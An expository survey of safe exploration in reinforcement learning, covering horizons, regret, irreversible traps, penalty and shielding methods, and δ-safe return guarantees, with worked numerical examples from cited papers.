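# Exploration limits and planning horizon in safe reinforcement learning

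## Horizons, regret and mistakes that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more numerical rewards. Safe exploration deals with trials that can go badly wrong. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely later. An agent in that position needs a rule for which states it may visit while it still knows little. Such rules depend heavily on how many steps ahead the agent plans and how far it may stray from familiar states.

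### Rewards, policies and regret

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a next state, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent can compute the best policy if it knows all the probabilities and rewards, but otherwise it has to learn about them by acting.

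Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small MDP in which an agent chooses between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The better choice depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, because a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. The left branch is therefore worth 10 and the right branch 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.5 the right branch is worth 12.5, more than the left. At γ = 0.9 it is worth only 4.5, because the penalty weighs almost as much as the reward of 50. At γ = 0.1 it is also worth 4.5, because the reward of 50 is heavily discounted. Agents with γ between roughly 0.28 and 0.72 take the right branch and incur the penalty, while more short-sighted and more far-sighted agents take the left.

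Regret is the reward that a learner loses over its whole run compared with a stated reference policy. Suppose the agent starts again at the fork after every trip and makes 100 trips. The policy "always left" collects 1,000 in plain, undiscounted reward. A learner that goes right on five trips before it settles on the left collects 950, so its regret is 50. For a run of T steps the definition reads:

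Regret(T) = reward of the reference policy over T steps − reward of the learner over T steps.

A learner is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, written o(T). Such a learner may still lose a great deal in total. If its regret is √T, it loses 100 in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in the first million, but its average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A learner with regret T/2 is not no-regret, because its average loss per step stays at one half however long the run lasts.

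### Four quantities called "horizon"

In a paper, "the horizon" could mean any of four quantities. The look-ahead, H, is the number of future steps the agent simulates before it acts. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is a rough measure of how far into the future rewards still count under discounting. The episode length, N, is the number of steps before the environment resets, if it ever does. The run length, T, is the total number of steps over which regret accumulates. A warehouse robot might simulate 20 steps before each move, discount at γ = 0.99 (an effective horizon of 100 steps), restart from its dock every 500 steps and run for a million steps in total. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the word "horizon", and the letter H, for the episode length.

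The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is the discounted value of a reward of 1 at every step forever. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets 1−γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. Under this interpretation, an agent with γ = 0.99 behaves as if the interaction will last about 100 steps on average.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away |
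|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Each further nine in the discount factor multiplies the effective horizon by ten. This limit is soft, since a reward at the effective horizon keeps a bit more than a third of its undiscounted value, and the rewards beyond it carry about a third of the total weight. Look-ahead has a sharp cutoff, so an event at step H + 1 does not affect the plan unless the planner adds an estimate of what comes after the last simulated step. At the fork, an undiscounted planner with H = 1 compares 10 with 0 and goes left. With H = 2 it compares 10 with 50 and goes right. With H = 3 it also counts the −50 and goes left again.

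Converting a horizon in steps to real time requires knowing how long a step lasts. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), which studies control of a rocket-type engine, fixes a window of physical time and derives γ from it. With a window of 100 time units and steps of 10 units, the effective horizon is 10 steps and γ is 0.9. If the controller acted once per unit instead, the same window would require γ = 0.99.

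The best effective horizon depends on where the rewards lie. In one grid world that Samiei and colleagues built, an agent had up to 5,000 steps to gather 40 scattered rewards, and effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps did best. In another, which contained a large reward that vanished after a time limit, a horizon of 128 steps did best. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) conjectures that performance tends to drop when the effective horizon is shorter than the episode, as when γ = 0.99 and episodes last about 150 steps, but the first grid world shows that this cannot be a general rule.

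*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective horizon" for a different quantity, a measure of how hard a problem is for a learner, and applies it mainly to problems without discounting.

### Why most guarantees need errors to be repairable

Most learners with a proven regret guarantee try everything. A common approach is optimism, where the agent assumes a little-known action is as good as the data still allow, takes it, and stops taking it if the results are poor. This works as long as each poor choice causes only a limited loss. Liaw and Plaut note that theorists usually ensure this in MDPs by assuming either that the environment resets after each episode or that the agent can reach every state from every other state.

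If the environment resets after every N steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the worst possible action loses the agent at most N in reward, and the agent keeps what it has learned. Resetting a simulator takes no effort. With a physical robot, someone has to watch the whole learning process and step in before the robot damages itself or, say, knocks the block it is supposed to stack off the table, as Nguyen and Cheng (2023) describe in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticizes common benchmarks for routinely supplying resets, although a robot in a home would have to learn in one continuous stretch.

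Nguyen and Cheng give an algorithm for which both the regret and the number of resets grow more slowly than the number of episodes. This reduces the dependence on resets, but someone must still rescue the agent when it fails. The proof also assumes that every episode begins in a state from which some policy avoids failure.

The alternative to resets is a world in which the agent can always walk back. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how long the walk may take by the diameter D:

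D = max over pairs of states (s, s′) of [ min over policies of the expected number of steps from s to s′ ].

The diameter D is the expected number of steps between the pair of states that is hardest to connect, using the fastest policy for that trip. An exploratory action may put the agent in a bad region from which it needs about D steps to return, so a single mistake can add about D to the regret. The diameter therefore appears both in their regret guarantee and in a lower bound that no algorithm can beat.

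MDPs with a finite diameter are called "communicating". Every state in them can be reached from every other under some policy, but a badly chosen policy may still never leave a small set of states. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example in which the connection depends on a transition of probability ε. The diameter is 1/ε, which is 10 steps for ε = 0.1, 1,000 for ε = 0.001 and infinite for ε = 0. The agent does not know ε and can take a long time to learn whether the connection exists. If ε is 0.0001, there is about a 90% chance that a thousand attempts will all fail, leaving the agent with the same observations as if no connection existed.

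A finite diameter also helps little in a short run. If recovering from a mistake takes a million steps and the run lasts ten thousand, the mistake is permanent in practice.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

The standard example of what happens when neither assumption holds is old, and a version of it appears in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) reduces it to three states and two actions. The agent begins in a start state. One action leads to heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to hell, where it receives 0 forever. The agent can't leave either state, and it knows all of this except which action leads to heaven.

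Let q be the probability that the learner picks action 1 at the first step. The learner has observed nothing that distinguishes the world where action 1 leads to heaven from the world where action 2 does, so q must be the same in both. The best policy collects about T in either world. If action 1 leads to heaven, the learner picks the wrong action with probability 1 − q, and its expected regret is (1 − q)T. If action 2 leads to heaven, its expected regret is qT. These add up to T for any q, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. A learner that always picks action 1 has no regret in the first world and regret T in the second. A coin toss gives an expected regret of T/2 in both, which in a run of 10,000 steps means an equal chance of losing nothing or 10,000.

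Better decisions later in the run cannot help, because by then no action makes any difference. A longer look-ahead does not help either. A planner with H = 1,000 can correctly simulate a thousand steps of heaven and a thousand steps of hell, but it still has no reason to prefer either action because it does not know which one leads to heaven on the first step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that regret can grow more slowly than T only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

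Changing the definition of regret can remove the difficulty on paper. Some work compares the learner with the reference policy only on the states that the learner visits. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that an agent in hell then counts as a success, because all actions there are equally good. Auer and colleagues instead compare the learner with an optimal policy that follows its own path, so their definition counts the full loss from missing heaven.

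Allowing the agent to abstain does not solve the problem either. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that may abstain in any round for a reward of 0. They consider the case where every input is far from anything familiar, and acting either earns a reward of 1 each time or causes a loss proportional to T. Acting even once risks a loss of order T, while never acting may forgo a reward of T, so regret of order T is unavoidable in the worse of the two cases.

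Caution can also perpetuate itself when the danger is much milder. In an example from *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026), a safe action gives a modest reward and returns the agent to where it was, while an exploratory action would reveal how the world works. The agent judges each action by a pessimistic estimate based on its current beliefs. If these estimates favour the safe action, the agent takes it and learns nothing, so its beliefs stay the same and it makes the same choice at every later step. If the exploratory action was better, regret again grows in proportion to T.

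Sometimes the information an agent needs is available, but its model discards it. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a limit on planners that predict only the average outcome of an action. In two environments with identical averages, the agent can cross directly to a goal in m moves or take a longer detour. In only one of them, crossing has a probability p of leading to an outcome the agent cannot escape. A planner whose look-ahead H is shorter than m must behave identically in both, and the time it loses in the two environments totals at least p(N − m)/2 moves, rounded down, where N is the episode length. With p = 0.1, m = 100 and N = 1,000, that is 45 moves. The bound grows with episode length because an irreversible outcome wastes all the remaining time.

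Any guarantee for a world with traps therefore needs an extra assumption, and researchers have proposed five main kinds. The first is early warning, which means that danger becomes visible within a few steps, soon enough for a short simulation to detect it and the agent to avoid it. The second is a way back, which confines the agent to states from which it can return. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), for example, the agent learns a second controller to return it to its starting state. The third is a known fallback, a safe action or set of safe states that the agent has from the outset and can use when a plan runs out. The fourth is a budget of harm, which allows some damage as long as its expected total stays below a threshold. The fifth is a mentor, a trusted person or policy that can show the agent which actions to avoid before it tries them.

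## The view that a short look-ahead is enough

In many physical tasks, an accident happens soon after it becomes unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second might need 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. If someone is standing in the road 30 metres ahead and the car cannot swerve, a collision is already certain, although it is still 2 seconds away. A driving agent that makes ten decisions per second can avoid such situations without simulating the whole journey. Before each decision, it only needs to simulate about 40 steps, which cover the 4 seconds needed for a full stop.

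Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021) build a method on a similar example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a failure but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. An engineer tells the agent which states count as failures, such as a robot lying on the ground. The agent has to find the irrecoverable states itself, because identifying them requires knowing how the world responds to actions.

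### The H* assumption and the penalty

The method assumes that there is a number H* such that, from any irrecoverable state, failure comes within H* steps whatever the agent does. For the car at 20 metres per second, H* is 40. In principle, an agent with a perfect model could then check whether a state is irrecoverable by simulating every sequence of H* actions from it. The state is irrecoverable if and only if every sequence leads to failure. Without the assumption, surviving H* simulated steps would not prove that the state is recoverable, because failure might still be certain at some later step.

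Thomas and colleagues do not forbid any actions. They change the rewards so that an agent that has failed receives −C at every step forever, and then work out how large C must be for an optimal agent never to take an unsafe action, meaning one that leads to a failure or an irrecoverable state. At best, an unsafe action earns the highest possible reward, r_max, for H* steps before the penalties begin. A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid failure forever, so at worst it earns the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. The penalty is large enough if the best case for the unsafe action is worth less than the worst case for the safe one. With discounting, and with both sides multiplied by 1 − γ, the condition is

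r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H* < r_min,

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this gives the following values:

| H* | Weight of the first penalty, γ^H* | C must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 151 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 23,000 |

For every finite H*, some finite penalty is large enough, so in theory the method also covers slow disasters. But discounting shrinks delayed penalties, so C has to grow exponentially with H* to compensate. At C = 23,000, the penalties after a failure total −2.3 million at the moment of failure, while a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth only 100. An agent that estimates these values from experience has to represent both on one scale, and a 1% error in the penalty total is more than two hundred times as large as the reward total.

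The penalty depends on how H* compares with the effective horizon. If γ is 0.999 instead of 0.99, an H* of 1,000 requires a penalty of only 1.7, but the agent then has to estimate rewards over roughly a thousand steps instead of a hundred. The engineer also has to know H* or an upper limit for it. *ROSARL* (2023) avoids this by having the agent estimate the penalty during training. In its basic version, the agent receives this penalty when it reaches an unsafe state, so it still learns from actual failures.

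### What remains of the guarantee with a learned model

An exploring agent doesn't have a perfect model, so Thomas and colleagues consider one that returns a set of possible next states for each action. They call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. The agent values each action by the worst state in its set, assuming that it will act as well as possible from there. If the model is calibrated, these pessimistic values never exceed the true ones. The choice of C ensures that every unsafe action has a true value below r_min/(1−γ), the value of receiving the lowest reward forever. An action whose pessimistic value reaches this threshold is therefore safe. If any such action exists, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe.

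The guarantee holds only where some action reaches the threshold. Far from the states that the agent has visited, a calibrated model may have to return a very large set of states, and if the set includes a disastrous one, the action gets a very low value. If no action reaches the threshold, the agent still picks the highest-valued one, with no guarantee that it is safe. Thomas and colleagues consider it plausible that the condition holds in states the agent has already visited, but this is of limited help for exploration, which requires going to new states.

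The algorithm Thomas and colleagues tested, safe model-based policy optimization, also departs from the theory. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state and picks one at random at each simulated step, so the agent learns from average predictions instead of the worst one. They found that averaging worked better, and suspect that using the worst prediction made the agent too cautious to explore. The algorithm also collects its first data with a random policy, before it has a model to look ahead with.

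In the 2021 experiments, the algorithm controlled four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The robots earned rewards for moving forward. An episode ended in failure if the robot fell over or, in the cheetah's case, touched the ground with its head. Thomas and colleagues tried look-aheads of 5 and 10 steps and used 10 throughout because it worked slightly better. Averaged over five runs, the algorithm's returns were similar to or better than those of four safe learning methods that do not use a model, with a fraction of their failures. Without the penalty, the algorithm learned about as quickly but failed more often. Larger penalties led to fewer failures and slower learning. These results support the view for robots that fall over quickly, although the algorithm did not eliminate failures.

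The proof covers only deterministic worlds, where an action in a given state always has the same result. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes. An action counts as safe if the probability of ever failing after it, with the best possible behaviour, is below p. Any other action must lead to failure within H* steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, a sufficient penalty exists only if qγ^H* is greater than p. They also say that q cannot exceed p, which makes this condition impossible to meet. The argument can work if there is a clear gap in risk between safe and unsafe actions. For example, if safe actions carry a risk below 1% and all others lead to failure within ten steps at least half the time, the formula gives a penalty of about 1.24 at γ = 0.99.

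### Planning a way around the danger

A penalty only discourages unsafe actions, whereas a shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces it if necessary. In model predictive shielding, a backup policy, such as braking to a halt, supplies the replacement. The shield simulates the proposed action and then the backup policy for a fixed number of steps. If the simulation ends in a stable safe condition, the agent may proceed. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. Every permitted action therefore leads to a state from which the backup policy can still reach a stable safe condition, so the agent remains safe indefinitely if the model is correct.

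The backup policy takes no account of the task, however. A robot whose way is blocked stops in front of the obstacle, even if it could safely go around it. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a planner that searches for a better replacement. It looks for a sequence of H actions that passes only through states from which the backup policy works, and scores each sequence by

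r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H · Q,

where Q is the agent's own learned estimate of all rewards after the last simulated step. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then checks its next move afresh. If the planner finds nothing, the backup policy takes over as before. The agent also trains on the planner's actions and receives a large negative reward whenever it triggers the shield, so it gradually learns to need the shield less.

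Banerjee and colleagues measure the loss from interventions by "recovery regret". For each state where the shield intervenes, they take the value of the best available action and subtract the value of the shield's replacement, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards in both cases. They average this loss over all the states the agent visits, counting it as zero where the shield does not intervene. Unlike the regret of a whole run, this measure excludes losses from having ended up in a poor region.

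They prove that recovery regret falls in proportion to γ^H as the planner looks further ahead. If B is the largest error in the learned estimate Q at the states the planner can reach, the loss from a replacement is at most 2Bγ^H plus a search error that vanishes with unlimited computation. This exponential decline can be slow. At γ = 0.99, looking 5 steps ahead reduces the bound by only 5%, and halving it takes 69 steps. If the planner considers ten actions at each step, the number of possible sequences grows tenfold with every further step. With a short look-ahead, low regret therefore depends mostly on how accurate the learned estimate is.

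Banerjee and colleagues tested the method with a look-ahead of 5 on thirteen simulated tasks, eight of which involved moving obstacles such as rotating walls with a narrow gap. Averaging their results for these eight tasks gives 21 shield interventions per episode, compared with 90 for ordinary model predictive shielding, a reduction of 76%. (The text of the paper gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1.) In one version of the hardest task, which had two thick rotating walls, the planner raised the return from −0.9 to 13.0. Three methods that only discourage failures during training had negative returns on all eight tasks, because their agents learned to avoid the goal along with the obstacles. These methods did as well or better on some of the simpler tasks with fixed obstacles.

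Planning each intervention took 0.4 seconds on average in unoptimized code. In a further test, an agent with a look-ahead of 1 did clearly worse than one with a look-ahead of 5. An agent with a look-ahead of 9 learned faster than the one with 5, but both ended up equally good. Extra depth thus helped most while the learned estimate was still poor. Safety did not depend on depth, because it came from the backup policy and a perfect deterministic model. In this respect the method is close to the view that every plan must end in a known safe state.

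### Shields and critics with a limited look-ahead

In the more recent *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) also found that a short look-ahead can be enough. They trained an agent on a small grid and then placed new obstacles across its usual route. A shield that only stopped the agent kept it safe but left it stuck. When the shield replanned with a look-ahead of 0, the agent went round in a loop. With a look-ahead of 1, it found a new route to the goal. Its paths from various starting points were on average 6% longer than the shortest possible, partly because it sometimes picked safe actions at random to escape from loops. A look-ahead of 2 reduced the excess to 5% but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds. As with the previous method, the safety guarantee comes from a fallback controller, which Jin and colleagues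 take as given, and looking ahead only improves the route.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) define safety in terms of the look-ahead. They train a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the probability that a simulated four-legged robot will stay on its feet for the next H steps. They train it on recorded runs, labelling each moment by whether a failure followed within H steps. When an action would lower the predicted safety too much, a filter changes the action as little as possible.

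Ju and colleagues trained the critic on flat ground and tested it on uneven ground with stronger pushes. A look-ahead of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance of safety and reward. A look-ahead of 50 steps generally did worse, particularly under strong pushes. They explain that failures further away are harder to predict, and that a critic trained on them tends to become overcautious in unfamiliar conditions. The filter then intervenes so often that it can cause failures. A longer look-ahead can therefore reduce safety when the agent has to learn to predict danger, even though it could not harm an agent with a perfect model.

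### Harms that take longer to appear

The main objection to this view is that a short look-ahead misses some harms that become visible only long after the agent could have prevented them.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The agent knows which transitions are possible but has to learn their probabilities. The shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for H steps with an estimated probability of at least 95%. If no action meets this standard, the shield permits those that are almost as safe as the safest one. In the "crossroads" environment, the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but risks failure. In "gravity", the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it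 in. The table shows the reward and the probability of failure for the final policy, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Look-ahead H | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: failures | Gravity: reward | Gravity: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

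At the crossroads, agents with a look-ahead of 6 or 75 failed as often as an agent with no shield. The danger became visible only at a look-ahead of 100, and the failures stopped completely. An engineer who tested only up to 75 would have concluded that looking further made no difference. In the gravity environment, each increase made the agent safer but reduced its reward. In the other three environments, the failure rate showed no clear trend. One of these simulates aircraft avoiding a collision, and its episodes last only 20 steps, so there is nothing to detect beyond that point.

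Looking further ahead worked at the crossroads, but the gravity results show that it can reduce the agent's reward. Some of that reduction comes from having to learn the transition probabilities. With a look-ahead of 100, the agent earned a reward of 19.86 at a failure rate of 4.5% when the shield used the true probabilities, but only 8.27 at 4.0% when the shield had to learn them. Errors in a learned model also compound with every simulated step.

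Another reply is to learn the long-term danger of a whole course of action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light, which is harmless until the light turns red. The agent chooses between "options", such as driving to the next intersection, each of which takes several steps. A critic learns the probability that the agent will complete an option without breaking a safety rule. After each step, it multiplies the safety of the current action by its estimate for the rest of the option. The estimates for earlier steps therefore reflect later danger, and the agent doesn't need to simulate the full sequence.

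On the larger of two simulated city maps, an agent that learned this critic during training committed 87% fewer violations than an agent that chose among the same options without a shield, and 83% fewer than one trained under a constraint on violations. With a critic trained in advance, the agent committed almost none. However, the critic counts only dangers that arise before the option ends, so the option's length still limits how far ahead the agent can detect harm. Ascari and colleagues also assume that the safety rules are correct and the sensors are free of noise.

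If the agent knows all the probabilities that matter for safety and the number of states is finite, it does not need a fixed look-ahead. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes the risk of each state by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's estimate from the estimates of its successors. The resulting shield guarantees safety throughout learning, but most exploring agents lack the knowledge it requires.

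When a shield tolerates some risk, small risks can also add up over time. The shield Brorholt and colleagues use does not account for the risks the agent has already taken. An agent that ran a 5% risk in each of twenty successive windows of H steps would fail with a probability of 64%, even though each window met the standard on its own. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this kind of problem has no perfect solution. A shield that permits no failures can guarantee safety while leaving the agent as much freedom as possible, but once some probability of failure is acceptable, no shield can fully do both.

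Engineers can also shorten the delay by changing what counts as a failure. A drone might run out of power 2,000 steps after it passes the last point from which it could reach a charger, and a look-ahead of 50 steps will not reveal the problem in time. If the engineer treats a battery level below 30% as a failure, and the drone can always reach a charger from above that level, the agent only has to look far enough ahead to stay above 30%. But the engineer then has to know in advance which early signs precede the harm, and Thomas and colleagues designed their method to avoid that requirement.

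## The view that the agent must always be able to return

The drone with the slowly draining battery would not have to simulate 2,000 steps if it checked before each move whether it could still get back to a charger. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) turned this kind of check into a precise rule. They point out that people learn similarly. A novice pilot keeps a model helicopter low enough that it can land safely if shut down, and a skier avoids a valley that has no lift.

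### Getting home with probability δ

The agent starts from a home state and explores until someone recalls it at a random time. From then on, it follows a return policy. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

Pr(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ.

This probability covers both the randomness in when events happen and how they turn out, and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. The user chooses δ, and by setting it to 0.98 accepts a 2% chance that the agent will not get back. Moldovan and Abbeel consider δ = 1 too strict for most physical systems, because there is nearly always a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the machine.

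The same return policy must work in all the worlds that the agent considers possible. Suppose the way home is on the left in half of these worlds and on the right in the other half, and the agent can't undo a wrong turn. Every world contains a way home, but an agent that doesn't know which world it is in gets back only half the time.

Planning with average probabilities is also misleading. Suppose a slope is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so an agent that keeps trying is almost certain to climb it eventually. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of staying at the bottom forever.

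### Why safety belongs to policies

Moldovan and Abbeel show that a list of permitted states and actions, though a simpler rule, is inadequate when actions have random results. In their example, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One then alternates between two actions and is safe at δ = 0.8, while the other keeps repeating a third action and is certain to end up in a trap. The risk in the shared state therefore depends on what the agent does there and how often.

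*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of repetition with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 for each step it takes. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where somebody wrecks the robot on an average of one trip in a hundred. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route earns 80, so a robot that makes a single trip has a higher expected score if it goes through the crowd.

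The robot's chance of surviving n direct trips is 0.99^n, which is 80% for 22 trips and 37% for 100. If its owner recalls it after a fixed number of trips and sets δ = 0.8, the robot may go through the crowd 22 times but not 23. By the 23rd trip, the safe route has also caught up with the direct route in expected total reward, at about 1,840 points each. A list that treats the crowd the same way regardless of the number of trips is therefore too lax for long runs or too strict for short ones.

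### A hard problem and a stricter substitute

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their proof translates a hard puzzle, 3SAT, into a question about getting home. In 3SAT, the solver has to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "x or y or not z", holds. In the translated version, the agent leaves home and waits for the recall. To get back, it has to pass through one of three states for each clause, and it can leave that state only if the corresponding part of the clause is true. The agent considers all combinations of true and false equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

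To avoid this difficulty, Moldovan and Abbeel calculate a lower bound on the chance of return and require the bound to be at least δ. They still plan with the average model, but subtract a penalty for each uncertain transition. In their grid experiments, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability the agent assigns to a move being possible. The penalty is zero when the agent is sure either way and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at p = 0.5.

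The algorithm first finds the return policy with the best penalized chance of getting home from each state. It then finds the exploration policy that is expected to gain the most new information while keeping the bound at δ or above. Both steps are standard problems with efficient solutions, and the agent repeats them after every move. Every policy that meets this constraint is δ-safe, but the algorithm also rejects some δ-safe policies. In one test, a step to the east had a 20% chance of cutting off the way back, and the algorithm treated that chance as about 40%.

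The first experiments used grids in which each square had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could go down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it saw only the squares next to it. An ordinary explorer, which received a bonus for uncovering new squares, went down into places it could not leave. The safe explorer avoided such moves until it had seen a way out. In randomly generated grids, it also uncovered more of the map, because the ordinary explorer stopped learning once it got stuck.

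In the second experiment, a simulated rover explored a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much each setting reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no constraint) | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
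| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious of the other three learned more than twice as much. At δ = 1, safe exploration was impossible. A constraint that used the average model without the penalty did as badly as no constraint, even at δ = 0.98. The result for δ = 0.70 needs some caution because it comes from a single map and the setting accepts a 30% chance of not returning. A less lucky rover could have learned very little at this setting.

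### How the recall time brings in the horizon

Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the agent is recalled with probability 1 − γ at each step. The agent therefore explores for about 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is the effective horizon. With a larger γ, it explores for longer and has more opportunities to get stuck.

As an illustration, suppose that each step of exploration carries a 1% chance of falling into a trap, and that the agent can always get home if it has avoided the trap. It is recalled after exactly k steps with probability (1 − γ)γ^k, and by then it is still free with probability 0.99^k. Adding up over all k gives

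Pr(return) = (1 − γ)(1 + 0.99γ + (0.99γ)² + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − 0.99γ).

| γ | Average time until recall | Chance of return | Allowed at δ = 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10 steps | 0.92 | yes |
| 0.99 | about 100 steps | 0.50 | no |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 steps | 0.09 | no |

The risk per step is 1% in all three rows. At δ = 0.8, the agent may take this risk only if γ is at most about 0.96, an effective horizon of 26 steps. With γ = 0.999, the risk per step would have to fall to 0.025%.

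The algorithm uses the same γ to discount the bonus for new information, so raising γ to give more weight to distant discoveries also tightens the safety rule. The recall can also come after a fixed number of steps. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter variant in which the agent must be able to return within a set number of steps, which would rule out routes back that take too long to be useful.

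### Inferring safety from nearby states

Working out a return policy for every possible world takes a lot of computation. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) simplifies the problem by assuming that actions have no random effects and that the agent knows where each one leads. The agent doesn't know which states are safe. Each state has a safety value, such as one based on the slope of the ground, which must not fall below a threshold h. Under these assumptions, repeating a move adds no new risk, so the method only needs a set of permitted states.

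The agent estimates the safety values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses noisy measurements at some states to predict the values at others. Each prediction has a confidence interval, which is usually narrow near the measurements and wide far from them. The agent also knows a limit c on how much the safety value can change per unit of distance. It needs to know at least one safe state at the start, since otherwise its first move could be a disaster.

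A new state has to meet three conditions before the agent may visit it. It must be safe, which the agent can infer if some permitted state s′ has a high enough value:

l(s′) − c · d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where l(s′) is the lower end of the confidence interval and d is the distance between the new state s and s′. It must be reachable, which means that the agent can get there in one step from a permitted state. And it must be returnable, so that the agent can get back to the permitted states by a path on which every state meets the safety condition. The return path can have any length.

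Later versions of the method use two sets of states. The pessimistic set contains the states that pass these tests when the agent assumes the lower end of each confidence interval, and the agent may visit only these. The optimistic set contains the states that pass when the agent assumes the upper end, which means they might be safe. The agent uses this second set to decide where further measurements are worthwhile.

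For example, suppose an agent moves among four squares in a two-by-two block. It is at A, with B and C next to it and D diagonally opposite, two moves away. The threshold h is 0, the safety value changes by at most 1 per move, and measurements at A put the safety value there between 1.2 and 2.6. The agent can move in either direction between A and B and between B and D. It can also move from A to C, but from C it can only move to D.

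| Square | Value inferred from 1.2 | Value inferred from 2.6 | Way back to A | Pessimistic set | Optimistic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2.6 | already there | yes | yes |
| B | 0.2 | 1.6 | direct | yes | yes |
| C | 0.2 | 1.6 | through D and B | no | yes |
| D | −0.8 | 0.6 | through B | no | yes |

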